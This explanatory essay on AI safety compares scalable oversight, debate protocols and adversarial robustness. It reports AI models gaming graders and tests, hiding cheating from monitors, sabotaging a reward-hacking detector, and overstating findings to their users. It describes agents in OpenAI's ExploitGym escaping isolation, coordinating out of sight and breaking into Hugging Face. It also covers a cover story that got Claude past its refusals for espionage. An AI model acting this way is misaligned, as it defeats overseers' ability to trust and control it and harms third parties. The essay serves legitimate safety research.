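Scalable oversight gets the same poor rating as ordinary RLHF because both reward the main model for whatever output the helper model that grades it scores highly. Training a model by imitation doesn't reward it for fooling a grader, but FAR.AI expects imitation alone to reach only about human level, and scalable oversight is meant for systems beyond that level.

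Repeating an audit can make it less reliable, even though the audit result isn't a training grade. A developer will be reluctant to scrap an expensive model after one failed audit, and will more likely adjust the training and run the audit again. Each repetition makes the developer a little more likely to end up with a model that passes because of a gap in the audit, just as the best of 1,000 outputs gets its high grade partly by luck.

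FAR.AI worried more about weak helper models than about a weak main model, because a well-intentioned model that outsiders can trick is not necessarily dangerous, especially if it can repair itself. That ranking makes sense for misalignment but is less convincing for misuse, where the problem is outsiders tricking a well-intentioned model. FAR.AI also warned that if no system ever becomes robust, hostile states could turn even a well-intentioned AI system against the people it serves.

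FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that someone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that this would happen only afterwards, and a 35% chance that it would never happen. It set a low bar for "solved", requiring only that attackers could not in practice cause a catastrophe. These are personal estimates from early 2023.

### Graders that keep learning

One reply to FAR.AI is that a reward model only has to be right about the outputs that the main model currently produces. Suppose the reward model overrates flattery. Training then makes the main model flatter more, and flattering replies appear among the samples that people check. People mark them down, and the reward model learns from the corrections and stops overrating flattery. The reward model may have many other weaknesses, but they do no harm until training moves the main model towards outputs that trigger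 them. On this view, poor robustness mainly makes training more expensive, because people have to correct more outputs.

Developers can also limit how far a model moves between corrections, and they commonly penalise it for drifting too far from its starting point. In the example with normal errors, picking the best of 10 outputs instead of 1,000 reduces the selected output's average error from 2.3 to 1.1. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's parameters change direction much more in training runs with reward hacking than in clean ones. They therefore tried a newer restriction, confining updates to the directions of a clean run. On mathematical reasoning tasks, this delayed the exploitation of shortcuts and better preserved performance.

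A more cautious developer could train a model against the current reward model, have people look for exploits, and then discard the trained model. The developer would correct the reward model and start again from the earlier version of the model, repeating this until people found no more exploits. The final model would never have received a reward for the exploits people caught, but the procedure would require much more human work.

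The reply holds if corrections arrive faster than exploits and the people making the corrections aren't fooled. Both conditions become harder to meet as models improve. Teaching a model to do something no person can do probably takes far more graded outputs than bringing out a skill it already has, and people can check only a small share of those outputs. Once people can no longer judge the outputs, the corrections have to come from the oversight method itself. FAR.AI points out that scalable oversight can stop a model from tricking the human judge, but not from tricking the human and the AI helper together. The helper could answer "I don't know" on strange outputs and pass them on for closer study, but only if it detects that they are strange.

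People also disagree about how much harm a temporary exploit does. It may only make the model less useful until the next correction. Or training may have produced a part of the model that works against its graders, and later corrections may make that part harder to detect instead of removing it.

The reply helps much less with a fixed safeguard that faces users. In training, the developer decides how long to optimise before the next correction and can discard the model if something goes wrong. After release, the attacker decides how long to search and keeps whatever the first success yields. Account bans and filter updates restore part of the developer's advantage, but not enough if the first success gives the attacker the missing instructions for a weapon.

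### Rewarding a model for fooling its overseer

An oversight method can pass a test because the model in the test never found the method's weakness. *Evaluating Oversight Robustness with Incentivized Reward Hacking* describes how to make such a test harder by rewarding the model directly for fooling its overseer.

The experiment used a simplified version of the word game CodeNames. A language model, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, received six good words and four bad words and gave a one-word clue. A fixed program then guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue and stopped when it guessed a bad word. The true score was the number of good words it had guessed before stopping.

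A simple program acted as the overseer and estimated this score. The researchers gave it flaws that resemble human ones. For example, a negligent overseer ignored two of the four bad words, while a biased overseer considered all four but underestimated how similar two of them were to the clue.

They compared three oversight methods.

- In direct scoring, the overseer estimated the score without help.
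- In consultancy, the model listed the good words it was aiming for, and the overseer judged whether the guesser would pick them all.
- In the critiques method, a second model also pointed out bad words that the guesser might pick first, and the overseer judged whether any of these objections was valid. This is roughly a debate with a single turn.

The researchers trained the model both normally and with an adversarial incentive. The incentive gave the model extra reward when the overseer rewarded it more than a reference overseer without the flaw did, and had no effect when the two overseers agreed.

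| Oversight method | Overseer's flaw | True score, normal training | True score, adversarial incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct scoring | None | 3.29 | 3.29 |
| Direct scoring | Negligent | 2.78 | 1.73 |
| Direct scoring | Biased | 2.69 | 1.46 |
| Consultancy | Negligent | 2.70 | 2.35 |
| Consultancy | Biased | 2.76 | 2.38 |
| Critiques | Negligent | 2.95 | 2.87 |
| Critiques | Biased | 2.60 | 2.40 |

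With direct scoring and a biased overseer, the incentive cut the true score by almost half, but the overseer's estimate fell only from 4.26 to 3.94. A developer who saw only the estimate would have noticed little change. Even without the incentive, training under a flawed overseer eventually stopped improving the true score while the estimate kept rising, as we would expect if training selects for grader errors.

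Critiques nearly eliminated the damage from negligence. The experiment's design guaranteed this, because the second model brings up the bad words that the overseer would otherwise ignore. Neither consultancy nor critiques was designed to correct bias, because the overseer still makes the final comparison. For example, an AI helper can tell a tired lawyer which clauses to read, but it can't easily help if the lawyer then misjudges them.

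The incentive did less damage under consultancy and critiques than under direct scoring, which is encouraging for scalable oversight. But the game is tiny, the overseers are programs, and the training runs had not fully converged, so the model might have found more exploits with longer training. A simple search that picked the best of several random clues exploited the flaws more than the language model did. With a negligent overseer and the incentive, the search's true score was 1.12 under direct scoring and 1.09 under consultancy, so consultancy did not protect against the search.

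The critic's task was also easy. The critic received no reward for misleading the overseer, and a commenter on the post noted that the game's rules largely prevent misleading criticism, because the strongest objection always names the bad word that actually limits the score. In a debate about a contract, however, a false objection might be as convincing as a true one.

### Reward hacking in commercial models

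In an Anthropic study, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) first taught a model ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments that Anthropic had used for its own models. As they expected, the model learned to cheat. It also began to misbehave in ways that no grader had rewarded, such as pretending to be aligned and cooperating with malicious people. When they asked it to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the tool in 12% of cases.

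The researchers made cheating unusually likely by explaining the tricks beforehand and choosing environments where they worked, so their result shows what can happen but not how often ordinary training causes it. It is still evidence against the view that temporary exploits only make a model less useful.

Standard safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. Describing cheating as acceptable in the training prompts worked better. The model still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The effect of mistakenly rewarding cheating apparently depends in part on whether the model learns to regard cheating as wrong.

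This study gives some support to the idea that solving oversight also solves misuse. A model that learned to cheat its graders also became more willing to help malicious people, so better grading in training could prevent some misuse even if nobody worked on preventing jailbreaks.

In June 2026, reward hacking made it hard to measure what a leading model could do. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the nonprofit AI evaluator METR (2026) tested it on software tasks. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half of the time. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

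| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If it had not noticed the cheating, its standard method would have produced the largest of them. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

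METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had previously tested with the same agent software. Yet when FAR.AI tested the model's resistance to hostile users in July, none of its 1,500 jailbreaks was universal. So a model can be strongly protected against users and still cheat frequently. This is unsurprising if much of the protection comes from filters for weapons questions, which aren't designed to detect a model reading a hidden answer file.

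METR found it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so visible, since more dangerous tendencies would probably have shown up too. It credited OpenAI with not training the model against its written reasoning, which reduces the pressure on the model to hide its intentions there. METR would worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already reported incidents in which the model tried to have another copy of itself conceal evidence of misalignment.

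Several later models have lower rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that the security company Gray Swan found reward hacking rates of 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. On a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the rates were 11% for Opus 5.5 and 78% for Grok, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*. In peralice's tests, Opus 5.5 cheated about 30% of the time. The rate depends on the tasks and on what counts as cheating, so a low number from one test is weak evidence that a developer has solved the problem.

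Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs on peralice's benchmark, far less often than Opus 5.5, but its cheating was hard to recognize. At first, peralice suspected that the graders had flagged those runs by mistake, because the model's descriptions of its work sounded honest. But the code used different numbers from the ones the model had reported. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on the Center for AI Safety's benchmark, told IT Brew that training may inadvertently teach models to evade monitors, because evasion can be the most efficient way to earn the reward.

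In METR's November 2026 tests, models continued to improve quickly on work that software can check but did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If models improve faster at producing work than at judging it, AI graders will fall behind the models they grade, and those models will have more grading errors to exploit during training.

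### Oversight also depends on robustness

The third premise of the reduction is that scalable oversight supplies correct labels where people can't. A reward model or critic can do this only if the model being trained doesn't find and exploit the grader's mistakes. Oversight therefore needs some adversarial robustness before it can supply the labels that would help prevent misuse, whereas the reduction assumes that robustness comes from oversight.

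This robustness overlaps with the kind that stops jailbreaks, and some of the same research should help with both. For example, a method that finds a filter's blind spots can probably also find a reward model's. But a training grader has to handle only outputs from the developer's own training process, and the developer can correct it along the way, though the outputs may be too complicated for any human to follow. A filter has to handle whatever strangers send it, most of which people can easily understand.

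Complete robustness would not solve oversight either. If the lawyers who label the training data miss a trap in a contract, even a perfectly robust grader will learn to approve the trap reliably.

FAR.AI saw more promise in alignment methods that still work when the helpers have exploitable weaknesses, which few people were working on in 2023.

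## Debate as a grader: a guarantee that tolerates some errors

If a model can exploit its grader, we can reward a second model for pointing out the exploit. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Two copies of a model argue in front of a weaker judge, who only has to decide which copy won. Debate is now probably the most developed proposal for a grader that catches what human judges would miss.

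Researchers usually call the debaters Alice and Bob. A debate about the contract could go as follows.

1. The developer asks whether the contract is fair to both parties. Alice, the copy that drafted it, answers yes, and Bob answers no.
2. Bob points to the definition, the payment schedule and the termination right, and argues that together they let the supplier cancel at will and keep the whole advance payment.
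3. Alice replies that another clause limits what the supplier may keep.
4. Bob replies that this limit applies only when the customer cancels.
5. The judge reads that one clause and picks a winner. One debater's gain is the other's loss.

Bob cannot win by inventing a problem as long as Alice can show that it is invented. If traps regularly lose debates, training should teach the model to stop writing them. Irving and colleagues note that after training, the developer can skip the debate and use the model's first answer, so running the trained model takes no extra compute.

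Their example is a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, in a field the judge has never studied. Alice claims that a lemma on page 1729 contains the first mistake, and the debate narrows until the judge has to check a single inference, which may include unfamiliar words. They expected this example to leave readers uneasy, because nobody knew whether people could check such steps reliably.

### Why a limited judge can settle hard questions

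The theoretical case for debate comes from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a program, H, whose running time grows only polynomially with the length of the question q (for example, as its square or cube, but not exponentially). Without help, H can answer the questions in a class called P. If an untrusted adviser can submit evidence for H to check, H can answer those in the larger class NP, which includes many puzzles whose solutions are hard to find but easy to verify.

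Debate adds an opponent. Alice submits x, Bob answers with y, and Alice's claim holds if

there is an x such that H(q, x, y) = 1 for every possible y

Each additional round lets H settle harder questions. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, then with perfect play H can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and no limit on time.

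Suppose, for example, Alice claims there are 78,500 primes below one million, which is two too many. She must also give the count for each half of the range. The two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is wrong, and Bob names a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds only one number is left, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some additions and one test instead of a million tests.

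The debate can be short because it follows only one path through all the possible arguments. But Bob has to know at every step which half is wrong, and the theorem assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues present the theorem as an analogy. The practical proposal depends on the empirical claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

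That claim can fail. In 2020, Beth Barnes described the problem of obfuscated arguments, which she had found in experiments where people debated counterintuitive physics questions. According to *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), debaters defending a wrong answer could build long, complicated arguments that their opponents could not rebut briefly.

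For example, Alice might defend the contract with 1,000 claims about how its clauses work out in different circumstances. One claim is false, but finding it would take more computation than either debater has. Bob may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say where the error is. Under the original rules, Bob then loses or at best draws.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a dishonest one with exponentially more. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. For the contract, they would have to explain every clause in full.

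*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol. Alice, the "prover", still breaks the claim into parts, but Bob, the "estimator", only estimates how probable each part is, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part.

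In a simplified version of the contract debate, Bob could give each of the 1,000 claims a probability of 99.9%. That allows for one false claim on average, which is enough to reject the conclusion. If Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, she can't reliably show that any of the estimates is wrong, so the obfuscated argument loses.

A correct argument of the same kind would lose too. The protocol is useful only if the honest prover can find a "stable" argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its parts change slightly. If no such argument exists, the prover cannot win even when right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this as an error on the side of safety. An early version of the paper had a definition of stability that made its main theorem wrong, and the July 2026 version corrects this.

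The theorem guarantees that an honest estimator wins *on average* against a dishonest prover, using about as much computing power as the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count a protocol as successful if it leads Alice to correctly answer almost all questions from a given distribution, but an attacker doesn't draw questions from that distribution.

### What the experiments found

Most early successes came from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. Irving and colleagues used a small image classifier as the judge and showed it only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. With six random pixels, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing pixels, and the liar had to commit to a false digit in advance, the honest debater won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%.

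Later experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could quote from but the judge couldn't read. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) recounts that in these experiments debate beat consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) also asked judges for probabilities, on the reasoning that debate can still be useful for oversight if judges at least know when they are unsure.

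The lawyers checking the contract have the whole text but lack the ability to work through it. Experiments without hidden information are therefore the closer comparison, and their 2026 results are more encouraging than the earlier ones, though not in every case.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had strong models solve programming and logic problems. A second copy of the strong model could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The table shows how much debate improved on consultancy in macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions.

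| Debater | Judge | Task | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points (7.3 with a simpler prompt) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the criticisms instead of just summarising them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule. Most of the gain came from judges who stopped approving wrong solutions, which is the right kind of improvement for a safety check. A single criticism was about as useful as a longer exchange.

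Carro and colleagues tested human judges on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics, with Claude Opus 4.5 arguing both sides. By design, about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the share of correct judgments from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy didn't help. The judges chose between two statements, so 57.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In most settings, weaker AI judges didn't improve by a comparable amount. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although the fall was not statistically significant.

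None of these experiments trained the debaters, so they don't show what happens once debaters have learned to exploit the judge. A Google DeepMind team studied this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). They trained a Gemini model, Alice, on mathematics problems, using the verdicts of a weaker Gemini judge as the reward. Without an opponent, Alice learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and Alice's accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

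When a critic, Bob, was trained at the same time, the judge remained reliable for much longer and accuracy did not collapse. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the known correct answers. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, on tasks without known answers, a developer cannot see when accuracy starts to fall and so doesn't know when to stop training.

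Bob also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, Bob's criticisms grew longer and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this by default unless developers restrict the players. They therefore limited criticisms to 150 words, which also leaves less room to explain a subtle error. With an even weaker judge, Bob made up quotations from Alice's solution. Debate makes a model less successful at exploiting its grader, but it needs a judge that is already fairly hard to fool.

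### A safety case built on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), written mainly at the UK's AI Security Institute, examines what else a developer would have to show before debate training could support a claim of safety. In its scenario, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman model as a research agent. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human work, and then sends out something like a research paper. The danger is that the agent sabotages the research, for instance by faking results.

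The safety case makes four main claims.

1. Training has taught the model to play the debate game close to optimally.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. This share stays below a limit, ε, while the model is in use.
4. At that error rate, the model cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third claim depends on continuing to train the agent. The system holds a debate on every action the agent takes, and the developer regularly retrains the agent on the results, so a model that only pretended to be honest during its original training would keep facing the same incentives. The finished paper gets a stricter check, in which a version of the model trained as a checker debates it n times. The company uses the paper only if it passes every time.

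To illustrate the fourth claim with invented numbers, suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions in one run, each with an independent one-in-10,000 chance of being harmful. The probability of sabotage is almost 10% if one harmful action is enough, but below one in ten million if sabotage requires five in the same run. Buhl and colleagues assume the worst about every remaining error, including that the model may combine its errors, but they still rely on sabotage needing more bad actions than the error rate allows. They reset the datacentre between runs so that errors from different runs cannot add up.

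Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone can currently make this argument convincingly. A model might deliberately avoid a strategy that would earn a high reward, so that training doesn't reinforce it. For example, the copy that plays Bob might never use the objection that would expose Alice. This is called exploration hacking, and they know of no robust way to rule it out. Human judges may also share systematic biases, and a paper can mislead its readers even if every statement is true.

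*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally. Engineers in established safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas AI researchers have tended to write theirs to justify a system after its development is over. Because the debate sketch relies on continued training, it is less vulnerable to this objection than it would be with a one-time test, but it covers only the research agent and a chosen set of hazards.

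### Low stakes and high stakes

The fourth claim uses a distinction from Paul Christiano's 2021 post *low stakes alignment*. A situation is low-stakes if any small number of decisions has very little effect, so only the system's average behaviour over a long time matters. The developer can then train the system on the decisions it actually faces. When circumstances change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before the damage becomes serious.

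Christiano's formal goal is that the system's total shortfall, compared with that of a fully aligned one, should grow no faster than

ρ · k · √T

Here ρ is the most damage a single decision can do, k is the number of decisions before retraining takes effect, and T is the total number of decisions. If T grows a hundredfold, this limit grows only tenfold, so the limit on the average loss per decision falls to a tenth. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple learning systems, but Christiano offers only informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

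The limit is of little use if ρ · k is large compared with everything at stake. When one decision can cause a catastrophe, better average behavior afterwards doesn't make up for it. Christiano therefore splits alignment into the low-stakes problem and the handling of catastrophes. Even when each decision is low-stakes, a system can still do harm through thousands of small decisions that nobody understands.

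### The same error rate with a hostile user

Suppose debate training leaves a model that makes a serious error in one reply out of 10,000. A researcher who asks 50 questions a day will get such an error about once every 200 days. It may waste a week of work, but a colleague or a later experiment will probably reveal it, and the developer can retrain the model. For this user, a guarantee that errors are rare may be enough.

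A hostile user can search for the error, and repeated attempts quickly turn a small chance of success into a large one. Retraining doesn't take back instructions the user has already saved, but it helps against the next attacker if the developer discovers what happened.

The harm a single failure can do matters here as much as whether the user is hostile. Mathematical guarantees of the kind Christiano has in mind can hold even if an opponent chooses every input, because each trick works only until the system has learned from it. A developer could plausibly accept some failures and retrain often if users were tricking a model into writing spam, but not if they were getting instructions for a biological weapon. A misaligned model that could do irreversible damage with one action creates the same difficulty, and Buhl and colleagues say their argument does not cover such settings.

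A second problem would remain even if the error rate were zero. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, and a criminal wants correct answers too. In version A, the user planned the fraud. If the developer asks the debaters whether the contract does what the user requested, the honest answer is yes, so debate would reward the model for making the fraud work. Buhl and colleagues leave misuse to other measures, such as logging and monitoring conversations. Irving and colleagues wrote in 2018 that debate "is not designed as a solution to robustness issues".

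### Debating every reply before release

A developer could change the question to whether a reply would help cause harm, and hold the debate before the user sees the reply. Debate would then determine which replies are released, as the perfect grader did in the thought experiment. Buhl and colleagues suggest a similar approach for high-stakes settings, in which the system generates many candidate actions and applies debate to them before taking one. They expect this to help but not to solve the problem completely.

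Elasky and colleagues found that one criticism provides most of the benefit of debate, which would limit the extra computation. If the criticism and the verdict each take as much computation as the reply, debating every reply would roughly triple the total, and users would have to wait for the verdict. Debating only the most suspicious 1% of replies would add about 2%, plus the computation for the filter that selects them, but the filter could miss harmful replies.

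The developer could also require a reply to pass several debates, as the safety case does for research papers. If one debate lets a harmful reply through 10% of the time, five independent debates would all let it through once in 100,000 times. But if the same argument fools the judge every time, five debates are no better than one. Requiring five passes also blocks more replies to honest users. If a single debate wrongly blocks 1% of harmless replies, five would block almost 5%.

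A hostile user can try to make the debates fail together, because the judge and the critic both read text that the user has influenced. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to imitate the judge without an attacker's help. A user could ask for a reply that includes a comment imitating the judge in the same way. Training the critic and judge on such attacks would help, but this is adversarial training again, and it may not protect against attacks nobody has thought of.

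### Debating whether a request is harmful

Requests are usually much shorter than replies, so debating them would often take less effort. In version A, Bob could point out that the user's stated business reason doesn't explain why the termination right has to be in an annex. A judge who would have accepted each request separately might then become suspicious.

But the debaters cannot reveal what they don't know. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two debaters cannot usefully argue about whether a coin came up heads if nobody ever shows it. The user's purpose is often hidden in the same way, and a more capable debater can only make a better guess. The judge could reward debaters for admitting ignorance, as Irving and colleagues recommend, but the company would still have to decide whether to answer the user.

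Debate might help more if the debaters could see the customer's whole history, because debate is best at finding the few important passages in a very long record. No reviewer can read 10,000 messages from every account, but Bob could pick out the four that together describe a plan, and Alice could show that they have an innocent explanation. Giving them this access would also mean searching the private conversations of many innocent people.

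Debate also would not settle which requests a model should refuse. Buhl and colleagues restrict their research agent to conceptual and empirical questions, excluding value judgments.

### Labelling the attacks that red teams find

Debate seems most promising as a way to label attacks during training. A red team might get a long technical plan that it cannot evaluate. Bob then argues that the plan would give a criminal real help, and Alice argues that an essential step is wrong or missing. Experts judge the narrower question that remains, and the developer adds the resulting label to the training data.

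A red team may produce thousands of difficult cases, far fewer than the billions of replies a popular service sends, and no user is waiting for an answer. The developer could therefore run several debates on each case and have humans judge them. Occasional errors do less damage here than at the release gate, because one wrong label among thousands changes the training data only slightly. Systematic errors are still serious because they would teach the model that a whole type of attack is acceptable.

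The debate transcripts would be dangerous. Bob has an incentive to show that a plan works by explaining the steps that the original reply left vague, and a reader could learn from Alice's objections what to fix. The company would have to protect the transcripts as carefully as the model's weights, and limit which experts could judge the debates. Training the model to win these debates could also make it better at designing weapons.

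Like the perfect grader, debate would give the red team little help with finding attacks in the first place.

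## Two real attacks: one directed by people, one begun by AI agents

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that a group of spies was using its model Claude to break into other organisations' computers. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, although nobody had asked them to. In both cases the intruders used other people's credentials and took private data. The first attack was misuse and the second was misalignment on the broad definition, so we can try the same safeguards against each.

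### The spies who posed as security testers

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

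The operators wanted intelligence and chose the targets. Their software split each intrusion into small technical tasks and gave them to copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude's training should have made it refuse to take part in an attack, so the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude it was doing defensive testing. The story was plausible because such firms break into their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate on its own, and Claude never had the wider context.

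Claude also misled the operators, though nothing suggests that it meant to. It overstated its findings, reported credentials that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. This was a small oversight problem, and a training method that made Claude's reports more reliable would have helped the operators.

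Claude's refusals were the first safeguard, but the cover story got past them. The next was Anthropic's monitoring. The company says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained, but does not say how long the campaign had been running by then. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began work on earlier detection.

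### How much of the work Claude did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find and develop a way into a system, and a human then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result and approving the next step. People also decided when to use stolen credentials and which data to take.

The percentage is open to doubt because Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests, and could observe only what passed through Claude. Those records would mostly not include the hours the operators spent building their software, checking Claude's false claims and planning on their own computers, so the human share may have been larger. The report also names no victims and includes no logs or traces that other security researchers could use to check the account. Anthropic has a commercial interest in how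 capable its model appears, although a report that its product helped foreign spies also reflects badly on the company.

The percentage matters less for classifying the case. It would be misuse even if Claude had done 99% of the work, because people chose the victims and lied to get its help.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a given software vulnerability into a working attack. An agent passes by retrieving a secret string, called a flag, from a target program. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber work to measure what the models could do. It relied on an isolated environment to keep the agents away from the internet and from each other.

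The isolation failed when agents found they could leave messages for one another in a shared internal service and, later, reach the internet through it. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) traced what happened next on METR's behalf, with Greenblatt on contract from Redwood Research. Roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and July 13, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and most of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

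Many of these agents had impossible tasks, in which the vulnerability they were given could not be used to get the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible. If that is right, models have passed at least 70 impossible tasks, presumably by cheating.

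Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without doing the tasks. They could have submitted these flags and passed, because OpenAI checked nothing else. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and believed that a scorer would also read the record of their work and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool the scorer.

### What the agents were after

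Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They had an AI system classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in task solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main motive for around 60% and the solutions or records for roughly 30%.

OpenAI describes the same behaviour as cheating by looking for solutions online, as Fortune (2026) did in July. The two accounts are closer than they seem because most agents had both motives and could use another agent's record for either purpose. The METR team did not have time to check the classifications carefully. Under either account, the agents were trying to get a passing grade without doing the work, which is specification gaming.

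Fortune also suggested that the models may not have thought of this as cheating, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The transcripts fit the employee's remark better than Fortune's suggestion, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another admitted the same but carried on because its task was impossible and its peers were doing it.

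A few agents behaved better. One identified the activity as malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, on the grounds that this would manipulate a real person. But in about 1,300 transcripts, the researchers found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none of them went on to tell one.

OpenAI traced part of this behaviour to training that took place well before the attack on Hugging Face. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. It found a way to copy the hidden original, and the grader mistakenly rewarded it. Another agent took control of its environment to change the time shown on a social media post, because the interface it was given could not do so. The grader mistakenly rewarded that too. This kind of probing became more common during one training run that contributed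 to the research model.

### Alerts that did not stop the tests

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded connected it to an ExploitGym run that was using an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. In early July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken over the shared service. It rebuilt the service and resumed testing on July 7. The leaders responsible for such incidents did not yet understand why the message board mattered.

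Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself on July 13 by locking the agents out. Many had already stopped the day before, for reasons the METR team could not determine. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on July 19 and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, after Hugging Face had publicly announced the breach.

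### An investigation that needed scalable oversight

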